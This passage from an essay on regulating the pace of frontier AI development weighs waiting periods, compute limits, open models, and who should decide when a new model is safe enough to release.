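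Regulators can enforce a speed limit only if they can define what they are limiting. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban on AI that improves itself would cover a coding tool that speeds up the training of the next model, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. Amodei's waiting period is meant to set a limit without banning either activity. But it applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might release ten small improvements and claim that none was significant. In estimating the delay, Lifland assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement.

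Limits on computing power are easier to check, though auditors may struggle to tell safety research from research on more capable models. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to customers. Lifland and colleagues propose that companies publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research, so that any company disguising other work as safety research would have to give that work away. But foreign rivals could read the published research too.

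Open models are harder to include because an American regulator would have to apply the limit before publication and could not apply it to foreign developers at all. If foreign open models improve mainly by copying the best closed models, slowing the closed models will slow them too, but if they improve independently, they will catch up. Industry leaders also disagree about this policy. Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, writes that Amodei and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had been on opposite sides over China and open models all year.

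Leicht's more basic complaint is that nobody has settled what pacing would mean in practice, so opponents attack plans nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive. Leicht expects governments to try pacing anyway, and worries they will adopt a flawed version if no one has worked out a better one.

### Who should control the pace

In August, Thierer discussed control of AI with Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech and Shane Tews of the American Enterprise Institute. According to the R Street Institute's *AI Governance and Open Models* (2026), they asked who should decide when a new model is safe enough to sell, and whether any central authority could keep up with a technology spreading through almost the whole economy.

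Koh and Sanguanmoo's main theorem partly answers the worry about regulators' knowledge, because their regulator doesn't need to know what the company knows. The regulator does need its own estimate, and will set the limit badly if that estimate is poor. Embedded evaluators would help if they reported to the regulator as well as to the company. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it.

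The proposals also differ in how much discretion they give officials. A 60-day wait for every company above a published threshold would be close to the general rules that Hayek accepted. A power to block particular models is much more like the handling of GPT-5.6 Sol. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland replies that disputed judgments are unavoidable while the science of measuring risk is so weak, but would still rather the government make them than the companies.
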